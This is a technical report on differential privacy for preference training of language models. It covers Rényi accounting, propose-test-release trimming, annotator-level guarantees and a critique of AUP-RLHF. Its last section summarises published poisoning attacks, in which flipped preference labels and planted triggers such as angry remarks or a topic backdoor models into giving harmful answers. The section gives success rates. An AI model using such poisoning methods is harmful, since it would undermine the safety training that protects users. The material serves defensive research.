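A training run repeats the private step thousands of times, and each repetition adds to the privacy loss. The simplest way to total the loss is basic composition. As *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. Over 10,000 steps at δ0 = 10⁻⁸, the tests' failure probabilities add up to δ = 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual target of 10⁻⁵. The trainer could lower δ0 to 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the pass threshold from 17.7 to 22.3 at b = 1. But the tests would still add 10,000 to ε, because each one adds 1/b.

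In practice, some outputs make it look more likely that a given comparison was in the data and others make it look less likely, so much of the evidence cancels out. Better accounting methods use this cancellation, while basic composition treats every step as leaking as much as possible, always in the same direction. The privacy unit is still one whole comparison, and neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one.

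### Rényi differential privacy

Let P and Q be the distributions of a procedure's output on two neighbouring datasets. For an output o, the ratio P(o)/Q(o) measures how strongly o points to the first dataset. With δ = 0, ordinary differential privacy limits the largest such ratio. Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, limits an average of the ratio raised to a power α, called the order:

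D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(o)/Q(o))^α], with o drawn from Q.

A procedure has a Rényi loss of ρ at order α if this quantity is at most ρ for every pair of neighbours, whichever of the two comes first. Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs with extreme ratios. As α goes to infinity, ρ becomes the ordinary ε with δ = 0.

Rényi losses at the same order simply add up. The ratio for two steps together is the ratio for the first times the ratio for the second given the first output, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The rule holds even if the second step depends on the first output, as it does in training, where each gradient depends on the current model. After T steps with a loss of ρ(α) each, the trainer can convert the total into an ordinary guarantee. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, uses the formula

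ε = T·ρ(α) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

This formula is valid at every order α above 1. Because its last term is large at low orders and ρ(α) is large at high orders, the trainer calculates ε at several orders and reports the smallest value.

The accounting needs the Rényi loss of two kinds of noise. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s times the sensitivity, it is α/(2s²). For Laplace noise of scale b on the safety margin, it is

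ρ_test(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln[α/(2α − 1) · e^((α−1)/b) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−α/b)].

At b = 1 this comes to 0.81 at order 4, and it stays below 1 at every order.

### The loss from one step

Wang and colleagues derived the Rényi loss of a single propose-test-release step using the same two cases as the ordinary privacy proof. The step adds noise σR if the test fails and στ if it passes.

If neither of two neighbouring batches is stable, both margins are 0 and the test itself leaks nothing. With probability 1 − δ0 the test fails and the noise is σ times the largest possible change. With probability δ0 the test passes by mistake. The trimmed sum may then differ by as much as R while the noise is only στ, so the noise is στ/R times the change. The average inside the Rényi formula is a weighted average of the two outcomes:

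(1 − δ0)·exp[α(α − 1)/(2σ²)] + δ0·exp[α(α − 1)R²/(2σ²τ²)].

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the loss.

If at least one of the two batches being compared is stable, their trimmed sums differ by at most τ. The noise is then at least σ times this difference, whether the test passes or fails. The noisy margin may also leak information, so the total privacy loss from the sum and the margin is α/(2σ²) + ρ_test(α).

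Theorem 4.3 of Wang and colleagues bounds the step's Rényi loss by the larger of the two results. The table applies this bound to their settings for handwritten digits: σ = 1.1, τ/R = 0.5, b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁸.

| Order α | Neither batch stable | At least one stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 3.66 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 10.59 | 4.22 |

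Up to order 4, nearly all of the step's privacy loss comes from the Gaussian noise and the test. From order 5, wrong passes account for most of it. The exponential for a wrong pass is about 2 × 10¹⁴ at order 5, so even after multiplication by δ0 = 10⁻⁸ it contributes over two million to the average, compared with about 3,900 from the correct outcome. Lowering δ0 to 10⁻¹² makes only one more whole-number order usable, because the exponent grows with the square of the order.

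These losses are still much too large to repeat at every training step. Ten passes through the developer's 30,100 comparisons, in batches of about 256, take 1,176 steps, so the total ε would be more than 1,000 at any order.

### Random batches reduce the loss

The table applies to a comparison that is in the batch. Each comparison enters a batch independently with probability q, here 0.85%, so most steps reveal nothing about a given comparison, and an observer cannot tell which steps used it. The resulting reduction in privacy loss is called privacy amplification by subsampling.

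*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko et al., 2026) gives an exact conversion for any mechanism. It implies that a step with parameters ε and δ on its batch has parameters ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and qδ on the whole dataset. At a sampling rate of q = 0.85%, a test with ε = 1 has a loss of only 0.0145. The failure probability also shrinks, because a wrong pass can expose a comparison only if the comparison is in the batch. Over 10,000 steps at δ0 = 10⁻⁸, the failure probabilities add up to 8.5 × 10⁻⁷, well below the target of 10⁻⁵, so including sampling in the accounting removes the apparent problem with δ. These results hold only if the code actually samples each batch this way.

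Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 uses the structure of the step to bound the Rényi loss. An observer who sees the noisy margin can update the probability that the comparison was in the batch from q to a slightly higher or lower value. The theorem applies a known bound for subsampled Gaussian noise with this updated probability, then averages over the possible margins. A trainer could instead put the figures from Theorem 4.3 into a general subsampling formula, but in Wang and colleagues' plots, the result from Theorem 4.4 is far below the general upper bound and close to the general lower bound.

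However, the theorem has strict conditions, which the main text mentions only as "certain conditions" and the appendix spells out. At b = 1, q can be at most 8.4%, which is easy to meet. But στ/R must be at least 4, so at τ/R = 0.5 the trainer would need σ = 8, about seven times as much noise as in the digit experiments. In Wang and colleagues' own settings, στ/R was only 0.55 for the digits and at most 1.32 elsewhere.

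The formula can badly understate the loss outside these conditions. For the developer's run at order 6, it gives 1.008 for the average inside the logarithm, but the true value is 13.9 if every gradient in the batch has length R. The formula is too low because it leaves out the exponential growth from wrong passes. When the conditions do hold, the correct version of the formula is in the appendix, since the main text omits a factor of 1/σ² from two of its terms.

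### A total for the developer's run

A trainer can avoid the conditions by combining Theorem 4.3's two cases with a result from *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021). Suppose P and Q are worst-case output distributions with and without one comparison in the batch. After sampling at rate q, the worst case for removing that comparison is the mixture (1 − q)Q + qP against Q, and the worst case for adding it is Q against the mixture. The noise is symmetric in both cases, so a reflection swaps P and Q, and adding the comparison therefore never has a larger loss than removing it.

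At a whole-number order, expanding the mixture with the binomial theorem gives

ρ(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ C(α, j)·(1 − q)^(α−j)·q^j·M(j), over j = 0, 1, …, α,

where C(α, j) is the binomial coefficient. M(0) and M(1) are 1, and for larger j, M(j) is the average inside the Rényi formula at order j without sampling. In the unstable case that is the weighted average above, with j in place of α. In the stable case it is exp[j(j − 1)/(2σ²)] times the expression inside the logarithm of ρ_test(j). The trainer calculates the sum once for each case and uses the larger result.

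For the developer's 1,176 steps, with the digit settings and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of 3.03 at order 5. At order 6 the total rises to about 620, because one term of the sum contains the very large exponential from wrong passes.

Approximate Rényi differential privacy can avoid that jump by setting aside an event of small probability and bounding the Rényi loss of everything else. *Adaptive Private-K-Selection with Adaptive K and Application to Multi-label PATE* (Zhu and Wang, 2022) applies it to a propose-test-release method that publishes the most popular items in a set of votes. Here the trainer can set aside the event that the comparison is in the batch and the test passes by mistake. Its probability is at most qδ0 per step, or 10⁻⁷ over the whole run, and the trainer subtracts that total from the allowance for δ. The table compares the two approaches.

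| Order α | Total ε, wrong passes in the Rényi loss | Total ε, wrong passes in δ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.68 | 3.69 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 6 | 620 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 6,000 | 2.79 |

The lowest total is therefore ε = 2.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, an observer who knows all the other data and starts out 50% sure that a given comparison was included could become about 94% sure whether it was. This guarantee covers a single comparison, not all hundred that each annotator contributed. Extending the run to 10,000 steps, or 85 passes, would raise ε to 8.1, with a best whole-number order of 4.

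The test accounts for about 60% of the loss per step, so reducing its share is worthwhile. Zhu and Wang found that Gaussian noise worked better than Laplace noise in their tests when many losses add up. The same change would help here because Gaussian noise has much thinner tails. Replacing the Laplace noise on the margin with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.5 lowers the total ε slightly, to 2.59. More importantly, it cuts the pass threshold at δ0 = 10⁻⁸ from 17.7 to 8.4. With F = 64, the test would then pass more often than not with up to 55 long gradients in the batch, instead of 46. Wang and colleagues note that other kinds of noise are possible but used Laplace noise throughout.

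The binomial sum also changes the comparison with training that has no test. Wang and colleagues treated σ = 0.7 without the test as equivalent to σ = 1.1 with it. By this calculation, the equivalent value is about 0.84, and the loss per step at 0.7 is at least twice as large. Compared with σ = 0.84, the test lowers the average noise variance if it passes on at least 56% of steps, rather than the 79% required when the comparison is with σ = 0.7.

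### Can other accountants do better?

A privacy accountant is a method or program for adding up privacy loss. The main alternative to Rényi accounting tracks the whole privacy loss distribution, the distribution of ln(P(o)/Q(o)) when o is drawn from P. To combine independent steps, the accountant convolves their distributions, as one would to find the distribution of a sum of dice. It can then compute the exact δ for any ε.

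Rényi accounting keeps less information, so converting its result to ε and δ loses some precision. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* compares Gaussian noise at s = 1 with a form of randomized response. Both satisfy the Rényi bound α/2 at every order α, but at δ = 0.3 the Gaussian mechanism has an ε of 0.277, while randomized response has an ε of at least 0.471. A conversion that uses only the Rényi bound must be valid for both mechanisms, so it gives an ε of at least 0.471 even for the Gaussian.

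Bok showed in October 2026 that Rényi accounting can still give a smaller total than accounting based on the full distribution, especially over many steps. This holds in one common setting, where every batch has the same size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. The Rényi accountant can use a pair that is worst only at the order in use, whereas the other accountant needs a single worst-case pair that covers every ε. The result is for ordinary private training without a test, so it does not apply directly to the trimmed sum, whose batches also vary in size.

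No published accountant seems to include propose-test-release as a ready-made option, but the parts are available. The trainer first finds the step's privacy profile, which is the smallest valid δ for each ε:

1. For the unstable case, the profile is 1 − δ0 times that of Gaussian noise at σ, plus δ0 times that of Gaussian noise at στ/R.
2. For the stable case, it is the profile of the Laplace test and Gaussian noise at σ combined.
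3. At each ε, the trainer takes the larger value. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* proves that a profile of this shape always corresponds to some pair of distributions, so the result can go into a standard accountant.

The conversion by Ganev and colleagues then accounts for sampling. Earlier software could do this only for mechanisms that simply add noise, such as Gaussian or Laplace. Finally, the accountant convolves 1,176 copies of the resulting distribution on a grid. It should round pessimistically, which guarantees that the reported ε is an upper bound, as *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) explains.

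A central-limit approximation, which treats the sum of many small losses as normally distributed, gives an ε of about 2.1 for the developer's run, compared with 2.67 from Rényi accounting. The approximation is not a guarantee, and 2.1 is probably too low because a single step can occasionally have a large loss, so the developer could expect tighter accounting to reduce ε by at most roughly a fifth.

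Ganev and colleagues warn that privacy loss distributions are not generally valid if the trainer uses earlier outputs to decide how much privacy loss to allow in later steps. The trainer can still adjust the trim level F based on the noisy margin, because the bound on a step is the same for every F. But a trainer who wants to lower σ after a series of passes should instead use Rényi accounting with a fixed limit on the total privacy loss.

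The accountant must also match the sampling scheme, so a trainer who changes how batches are drawn cannot assume that the old total still holds. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) covers training that assigns each record to randomly chosen steps. But *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) explains that existing accountants of this kind cannot handle the scheme when noise is correlated between steps.

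### What the total leaves out

The figure of 2.67 covers one training run whose settings the developer chose without looking at the private comparisons. The privacy loss from any other use of those comparisons, including discarded runs from a search over settings, has to be counted separately.

Label filtering is easier to overlook. Suppose the developer collects five votes on each pair of answers, deletes the votes that disagree with the majority, and discards any tied panel. If a panel splits 3–2, removing one majority vote creates a tie, so the training set loses three votes instead of one. The guarantee for one record must then cover three. By the standard rule for groups, ε rises from 2.67 to 8.0 and δ from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.002. A filter applied to each comparison separately, such as a length limit, avoids this problem because adding or removing one comparison cannot affect whether another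 is kept.

The same caution applies to other preparation that uses the whole dataset. Ganev and colleagues count private preprocessing and the main algorithm toward the same total privacy loss, and a developer who calculates a scaling constant or a list of common topics from the private comparisons should do the same.

Evaluation can also leak private information. If the developer tests the model on 3,000 held-out private comparisons and publishes the exact accuracy, the training guarantee does not protect those comparisons. Adding Laplace noise of scale 10 to the number of correct answers protects them with ε = 0.1, because adding or removing one comparison changes that number by at most one. The noise usually moves the reported accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because no comparison is in both the training set and the test set, the training and evaluation losses do not add up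 for any one comparison. But using the held-out results to choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop is a further use of private data, and the privacy loss from repeated checks adds up.

### When policy training is free

Training the language model against a private reward model is post-processing, so it adds no further privacy loss, however many steps it takes, as long as it never uses the preference data again. The method of Cho and Sun meets this condition.

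That condition covers the prompts too. The obvious source of prompts for reinforcement learning is the set that the annotators have already judged. If the privacy unit is a whole comparison, reusing those prompts breaks the guarantee even if the trainer never looks at the labels again. The developer should instead use public prompts or ones written for the purpose. If the prompts are public and the guarantee covers only the labels, reusing the prompts adds no privacy loss.

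Nor can a private reward model undo the leak from a reference model that the developer fine-tuned on the annotators' preferred answers without protection.

Some pipelines use the preference data in both stages, and Cho and Sun describe two ways to stay within the privacy budget when they do. The trainer can split the comparisons between the stages, or use all of them in both and divide the budget. Either choice makes the reward model less accurate than it would be with all the data and the whole budget. With DPO, every training step uses the private comparisons and counts towards the total privacy loss.

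## Protecting annotators who give many labels

The developer's total of ε = 2.67 covers one comparison, but each annotator contributed a hundred. An observer could infer how an annotator feels about religion or drugs from a tendency across all hundred labels, without knowing any particular one.

### From one label to a hundred

With δ = 0, a procedure that is ε-private for one label is mε-private for m labels, a rule called group privacy. Two datasets that differ in m labels are m single-label changes apart, and each change can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε. When δ is above zero, it also grows with m, and much faster than ε does. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites the rule that m records have a privacy loss of mε and a failure allowance of δ·(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). In the developer's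 run, the guarantee for five comparisons from one person has ε = 13.4 and δ = 0.47. With six, δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a version of the rule for Rényi accounting. For a group of 2^c records, the order falls from α to α/2^c, and the loss at the new order is 3^c times the original loss, provided α is at least 2^(c+1). A hundred labels need c = 7, so the developer would have to start from order 256. The run's total loss at that order is already above 100,000, and it would have to be multiplied by 2,187.

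The bound is tighter for Gaussian noise without sampling. Its privacy loss is ρα at every order α, and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that a loss of this form grows only with the square of the group size. Four labels therefore multiply the loss by 16, whereas the general Rényi rule gives 36. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) notes that nobody can improve the general rules for all mechanisms at once, so a better bound must use the structure of a particular training method. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) takes that approach for training on random batches.

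Even with exact accounting, the developer's run would not adequately protect an annotator who gives a hundred comparisons, because the accounting relies on most batches containing none of the protected data. A given comparison appears in only 0.85% of batches, but at least one of the annotator's hundred appears in 57%, and about 5% of batches contain three or more of them.

Another option is to give each label a smaller share of the privacy budget. If randomized response has to protect 50 labels from one person at a total ε of 3, each label gets ε = 0.06, and the method keeps the true answer only 51.5% of the time. Asking each person for more labels at the same total ε reduces the information collected. On questions where opinion is nearly even, 1,800 annotators who each give 50 such labels supply about as much information as 80 unrandomized labels. If each gave a single label at the full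 ε of 3, they would supply about as much as 1,500 unrandomized labels.

### Moving the guarantee to the annotator

Four changes to the training procedure make the annotator the privacy unit. From here on, unless stated otherwise, two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing all of one annotator's data turns one into the other.

The simplest change is to cap the number of labels each annotator contributes. Chua and colleagues tested caps on the Enron email collection by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model, with each sender as one privacy unit. The median sender had two emails and the busiest had 5,049. The researchers calculated the privacy loss for each sender's capped records with a tight form of group privacy. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

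| Total ε per sender | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| No privacy | 23.0 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

A higher cap on emails per sender brings in more varied data but also more noise, so the best cap rises with ε. Choosing each sender's longest emails instead of random ones mattered less than the cap, lowering perplexity by at most 0.3.

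The next change is to sample annotators instead of labels. At each step, the trainer includes each annotator with probability q and takes some labels from everyone included. Annotators then replace comparisons as the unit in the privacy accounting, so group privacy is not needed.

The trainer also averages each annotator's gradients before clipping. Chua and colleagues call this combination of sampling, averaging and clipping user-wise DP-SGD, after DP-SGD, the usual name for training with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise. Averaging helps because group privacy bounds the case where all of a person's gradients are as long as possible and point the same way, which rarely happens. If the gradients of 100 comparisons point in unrelated directions, their average is a tenth as long as a typical one, so the trainer can use a clipping bound ten times smaller, with a tenth of the noise.

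Finally, the safety margin has to be measured in annotators. In the trimmed sum, L becomes the number of annotators in the batch whose average gradient is longer than τ, and the margin is still F − L. Nobody seems to have published this version, so this report's figures for it are calculations.

Averaging also improves the test. Suppose the trainer rescales each gradient for the distance between answers, as before, and each annotator gives 100 labels on comparisons with the same score gap. Hostile annotators always choose the worse answer. The average gradients then have these lengths:

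| Gap the model has learned | Honest annotator | Hostile annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.088 |

With single labels, honest labels that disagreed with the model outnumbered hostile labels, and at a gap of 1 the test failed almost every time. With many labels per annotator, the averages of honest and fully hostile annotators differ clearly, because an honest annotator disagrees with the model on only some labels and a fully hostile one disagrees on all of them. With τ = 0.06, only hostile annotators are classified as long at gaps of 1 and 2, and no annotators are at the start of training.

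Real gradients will share some directions, which makes the averages longer. If a person's gradients have an average cosine similarity of 0.01, the starting length rises from 0.05 to 0.07, everyone's average exceeds τ and the test fails. The length also depends on the number of labels. At a gap of 2, an honest annotator with ten labels has an average of length 0.10 and looks more hostile than the hostile annotators with a hundred. The trainer should therefore draw the same number of labels from each person and use public data to choose τ.

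### How many annotators a batch needs

When the privacy unit grows to a whole annotator, the pass threshold at b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁸ is still 17.7, but it now counts annotators. A batch of 50 annotators with F set to a quarter of the batch has a margin of at most 12, so it passes 0.2% of the time even if every gradient is short. The batch needs about 110 annotators to have a 99% chance of passing when 5% of them are hostile. Replacing the test's Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.5 reduces the requirement to about 60.

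A batch of 110 is more than a third of the developer's 301 annotators, so sampling adds very little privacy. The table shows the total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ for ten passes with batches of 110 and the noise settings used earlier (σ = 1.1, b = 1 and τ/R = 0.5).

| Annotators | Share sampled per step | Steps | Total ε per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 37% | 27 | 20 |
| 3,603 | 3.1% | 328 | 5.7 |
| 13,000 | 0.85% | 1,182 | 2.7 |

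With the 301 annotators, even three steps would give an ε of about 6.7. A dataset the size of Community Alignment does much better but still offers weak protection. The developer would need about 13,000 annotators to give each person the protection that a single comparison had before. Collecting more labels from the same 301 people would not help, because the accounting depends on the number of people and steps.

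### AUP-RLHF, the closest published method

Zhang and colleagues built AUP-RLHF, a similar method for preference data. It tests whether annotators' gradients are close together, rather than how long they are. Its core is a private averaging procedure from *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi and Liu, 2023). Each step of training the reward model works as follows.

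1. The trainer draws a random batch of annotators and averages each one's gradients.
2. For each annotator, the trainer counts how many people in the batch, including that annotator, have an average within distance τ. The mean of these counts is the concentration score, which equals the batch size if everyone is close together.
3. A private test checks whether the score is above four fifths of the batch size. If it fails, training halts.
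4. If it passes, the trainer counts again, now within a distance of 2τ. Annotators close to at least two thirds of the batch stay in and those close to fewer than half are dropped. Between these limits, the chance of staying rises steadily from 0 to 1.
5. The trainer averages the remaining gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to τ divided by the batch size, and updates the model.

This procedure applies propose-test-release to people, with τ as the proposed bound, the score as the safety margin, and a halt as the refusal. The random removal in step 4 keeps the result stable because one annotator's new answers only slightly change each other person's chance of staying in the batch. With a fixed cutoff, those answers could push many others out at once.

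The method compares gradients with each other, so unlike trimming by norm, it can detect one that points the wrong way. But it can handle only a few outliers. If a share x of the gradients in a batch are far from all the others and from one another, the score is roughly (1 − x)² times the batch size, which falls below four fifths of the batch size once x exceeds 10.6%. A sincere minority of 15% with different tastes could therefore stop the training, and attackers could do so deliberately.

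Asi and Liu recount that Ghazi and colleagues had already used propose-test-release in a different way in 2023, for convex problems where each person contributes many records. That method needs few people, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial.

### A test that is charged once

The test in step 3 is AboveThreshold, a standard tool for asking a series of questions and stopping at the first negative answer. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold once at the start and fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the score at each step. If one annotator can change each score by at most 1, the whole series is ε-private with δ = 0, regardless of the number of steps.

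Passed tests use no extra privacy budget because all the tests share one noisy threshold. Suppose a run passes 100 tests and fails the next one, and one annotator's data then change. Every score may fall by 1, but if the noisy threshold is also 1 lower, all 100 tests still pass. Shifting the threshold by 1 changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). For the last test to still fail, its own noise may have to shift by 2, which contributes another factor of e^(ε/2).

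The trimmed sum spends privacy budget on a test at every step, but training can continue after a test fails. With AboveThreshold, a trainer who wants to continue after a failure has to start a new series of tests and spend more budget. Asi and Liu's algorithm returns its starting point after a halt, but privacy does not require this. The updates before the halt were already private, so the trainer can keep the resulting model.

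Whether AboveThreshold or separate tests cause less privacy loss depends on the number of annotators. AboveThreshold uses noise of scale 2.67 when its own ε is 1.5. With 1,800 annotators in batches of 50, sampling adds so much protection that 180 separate tests with this noise have a combined ε of only about 0.8, at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 301 annotators in batches of 110, just 27 separate tests have a combined ε of about 4.2. AboveThreshold is therefore better for a small group and separate tests for a large one, unless the trainer can also account for the protection from sampling in AboveThreshold.

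### What the theory promises

Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for a reward that is linear in d known features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, no method that protects each annotator can guarantee an error in the reward weights below

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m·n·ε),

where n is the number of annotators and m the number of labels from each. The first term would be there without privacy and the second is the price of privacy. AUP-RLHF matches the first term, and its second is d times larger than the lower bound. For randomized response, the error bound is d·√m/(√n·ε), which rises with the number of labels per person. Under AUP-RLHF, extra labels reduce the error, as one would hope.

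The accuracy proof describes a very different training run from the one in the experiments. It uses all the annotators at every step and takes on the order of (mn)² steps, or about eight billion for 1,800 people with 50 labels each. The formula for τ is also impractical, because at 50 labels per person it sets τ to at least 16L, where L bounds the length of an answer's feature vector. The proof assumes gradients no longer than 4L, so two average gradients can be at most 8L apart. Every batch would therefore pass and nobody would be removed, but training would add more noise than with ordinary clipping.

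The printed noise formula also has a mistake. It makes the noise multiplier σ proportional to

(n/ñ)·ε/√(T·ln(1/δ)),

where ñ is the number of annotators in a batch and T the number of steps. Noise would thus increase as the privacy requirement became weaker, and decrease as training got longer. Asi and Liu's original has ε in the denominator and √T in the numerator. The expression that Zhang and colleagues needed appears to be exactly the reciprocal of the one they printed. The mistake probably did not affect their results, because they recommend computing σ with a software library, and the noise levels they report do fall as ε rises.

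Other problems go back to Asi and Liu's proof and matter to anyone who wants a valid ε rather than a growth rate:

- Replacing one annotator can change the concentration score by almost 2, because that person appears in the pairs twice. AboveThreshold's guarantee assumes a change of at most 1, so the test can lose up to twice the stated privacy.
- The proof says that one person's data change each other annotator's chance of staying by at most 1/n. The rule in step 4 allows 6/n.
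- One annotator's effect on the average is bounded by a term that includes a logarithm of roughly 20, but the noise allows only for that logarithm's square root.

More noise would repair all three without changing the growth rates, apart from logarithms.

The privacy proof also requires at least 40·ln(4T/δ)/ε annotators in each average. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 50. Five passes over 1,800 annotators take at least 180 steps, so each batch would need about 240 annotators at ε = 3 or 90 at ε = 8. With only 50, the noise in the test is large enough to pass batches that should fail. The proof requires a true score above two thirds of the batch, or 33, and a batch passes the test if its noisy score reaches 40. At ε = 3, a batch with a true score of 33 would still pass about 5% of the time, although the target δ is 10⁻⁵.

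A batch of 50 also makes runs halt. At ε = 3, the noise alone would stop about five runs in six before step 180, even if all the annotators agreed perfectly at every step. Zhang and colleagues do not say how often their runs halted.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on continuing IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment and on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used 2,500 annotators with ten labels each for IMDb and 1,800 with 50 each for TL;DR. For each task, they privately trained the last layer of a small text classifier as the reward model, then used that model to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. They compared AUP-RLHF with randomized response, group privacy and user-wise DP-SGD at ε = 3 and ε = 8, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

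On the film reviews, AUP-RLHF earned higher reward than the other private methods for the same amount of drift from the starting model. On the summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with that of the model before preference training. AUP-RLHF again did best, but at ε = 3 every private method won less than half the time. With Gemma, AUP-RLHF won 39% of comparisons at ε = 3, so the developer would have done better to skip preference training. At ε = 8 it won 63%, a useful improvement, but that setting would let an observer who knew all the other data go from 50% to 99.97% confidence about an annotator's answers.

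The advantage over user-wise DP-SGD comes from lower noise, which Zhang and colleagues report for several numbers of labels per annotator:

| ε | Labels per annotator | AUP-RLHF | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.086 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.189 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.139 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.461 | 1.182 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.366 | 1.101 |
| 1 | 50 | 2.429 | 2.402 |

At ε = 8, the noise is between a quarter and a sixth of user-wise DP-SGD's. At ε = 1 with 50 labels per annotator, this advantage disappears. The noise rises with the number of labels per annotator because the total number of labels was fixed, which left fewer annotators in each batch. The noise is also proportional to τ, which the published settings do not include, so other researchers cannot easily check these figures. If the stated ε requires more noise to be valid, the advantage will shrink.

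The annotators appear to be simulated. Zhang and colleagues chose the numbers of people and labels and mention no annotator identifiers, and IMDb records whether a review is positive, not which of two texts somebody preferred. If they divided one pool of examples among simulated annotators at random, every annotator has the same tastes on average. This is ideal for the method, because the annotators' averages then differ only by chance and get closer as each person gives more labels. The averages of real annotators who disagree about religion or politics would stay apart however many labels they gave.

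The evidence from real data is less encouraging. Chua and colleagues ran Asi and Liu's algorithm, on which AUP-RLHF is based, in fine-tuning experiments where the privacy units were email senders and books. They concluded that its assumptions, such as that everyone's data comes from one distribution, could be too restrictive for real applications.

### Other work since then

*Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) makes the averaging approach much faster in theory. One of its algorithms removes outliers from random batches of users and combines AboveThreshold with the privacy gain from sampling, which the plain version does not get. Another divides the users into groups, trains a model on each group and removes outliers among the models. To test how close the models are, it adds Laplace noise of scale 20/ε, which is more than enough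 for a score that can change by 2.

That second algorithm would not work for the developer because it needs more groups than there are annotators. It requires 100·ln(20nm·e^ε/δ)/ε groups, or about 930 at ε = 3 for 301 annotators with 100 labels each. Lowy and colleagues chose such constants to make a proof work, so a careful implementation might need fewer groups, but they report no experiments on preference data.

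Recent work on private preference training, including that of Cho and Sun, has mostly protected units smaller than a whole person. Group privacy could extend the single-label method of Jiang and colleagues to a whole person, but it would make the gradients much noisier. The method replaces the weight ψ on each DPO gradient, which is always between 0 and 1, with a random value that is correct on average. At ε = 1, this value is ψ + 0.6 or ψ − 1.6. If a person gives 50 labels under a total ε of 3, each label gets ε = 0.06, and the value is ψ + 16 or ψ − 17 with almost equal probability.

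Combining the two approaches might do better. AUP-RLHF's definition protects only an annotator's labels, but its averaging step adds noise in every direction, as if the texts were secret too. When the texts are public, changing an annotator's 50 labels can move their average gradient only within the space spanned by 50 known directions. Jiang and colleagues use this fact to protect a single label, but nobody seems to have used it to protect all of an annotator's labels together.

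## What poisoned labels can still do

A privacy guarantee for each annotator does little to limit what fifteen annotators can do together. They control about 5% of the labels, and published attacks have succeeded with a smaller share.

### How much poison it takes

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, attacked models that learn from Anthropic's preference data. They added angry remarks to some of the violent requests and reversed the labels to mark the harmful answer as preferred. They then tested each trained model on violent requests with angry remarks it had never seen, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

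| Model | Poisoned share | Harmful answers, angry violent requests | Harmful answers, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1% | 42.2% | 14.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 61.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 76.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 71.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 85.6% | 28.1% |

One per cent of the developer's data is 301 comparisons, or the work of three annotators.

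The planted remarks probably do not explain the whole difference between the last two columns. When the researchers instead planted a single rare word at the 1% rate, Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of requests with unseen triggers. Reversing labels on violent requests seems to weaken a model's refusals more generally.

Training through a separate reward model and PPO helped only a little. For Gemma-2B at 1%, the rate fell from 61.7% to 57.3%. The poisoned data also went into the fine-tuning stage before DPO, so a defence that covers only preference training would not protect that stage.

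If the developer writes the prompts, the fifteen annotators cannot add remarks to them, but they can still treat a subject as the trigger and mislabel only the comparisons that mention it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested such triggers, though in ordinary fine-tuning data rather than preference labels. In one task the trigger was any text about AI, so they did not need to edit the inputs. Across 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario, poisoning between 2% and 10% of the data produced the attacker's chosen behaviour on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs.

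Benchmark scores rose in all 30 cases, so a good score is no evidence that the data are clean. Poisoning could affect even a developer who uses outside data only to choose τ and F, because an attacker could distort the gradient norms of a public preference dataset and lead the developer to set τ too high.

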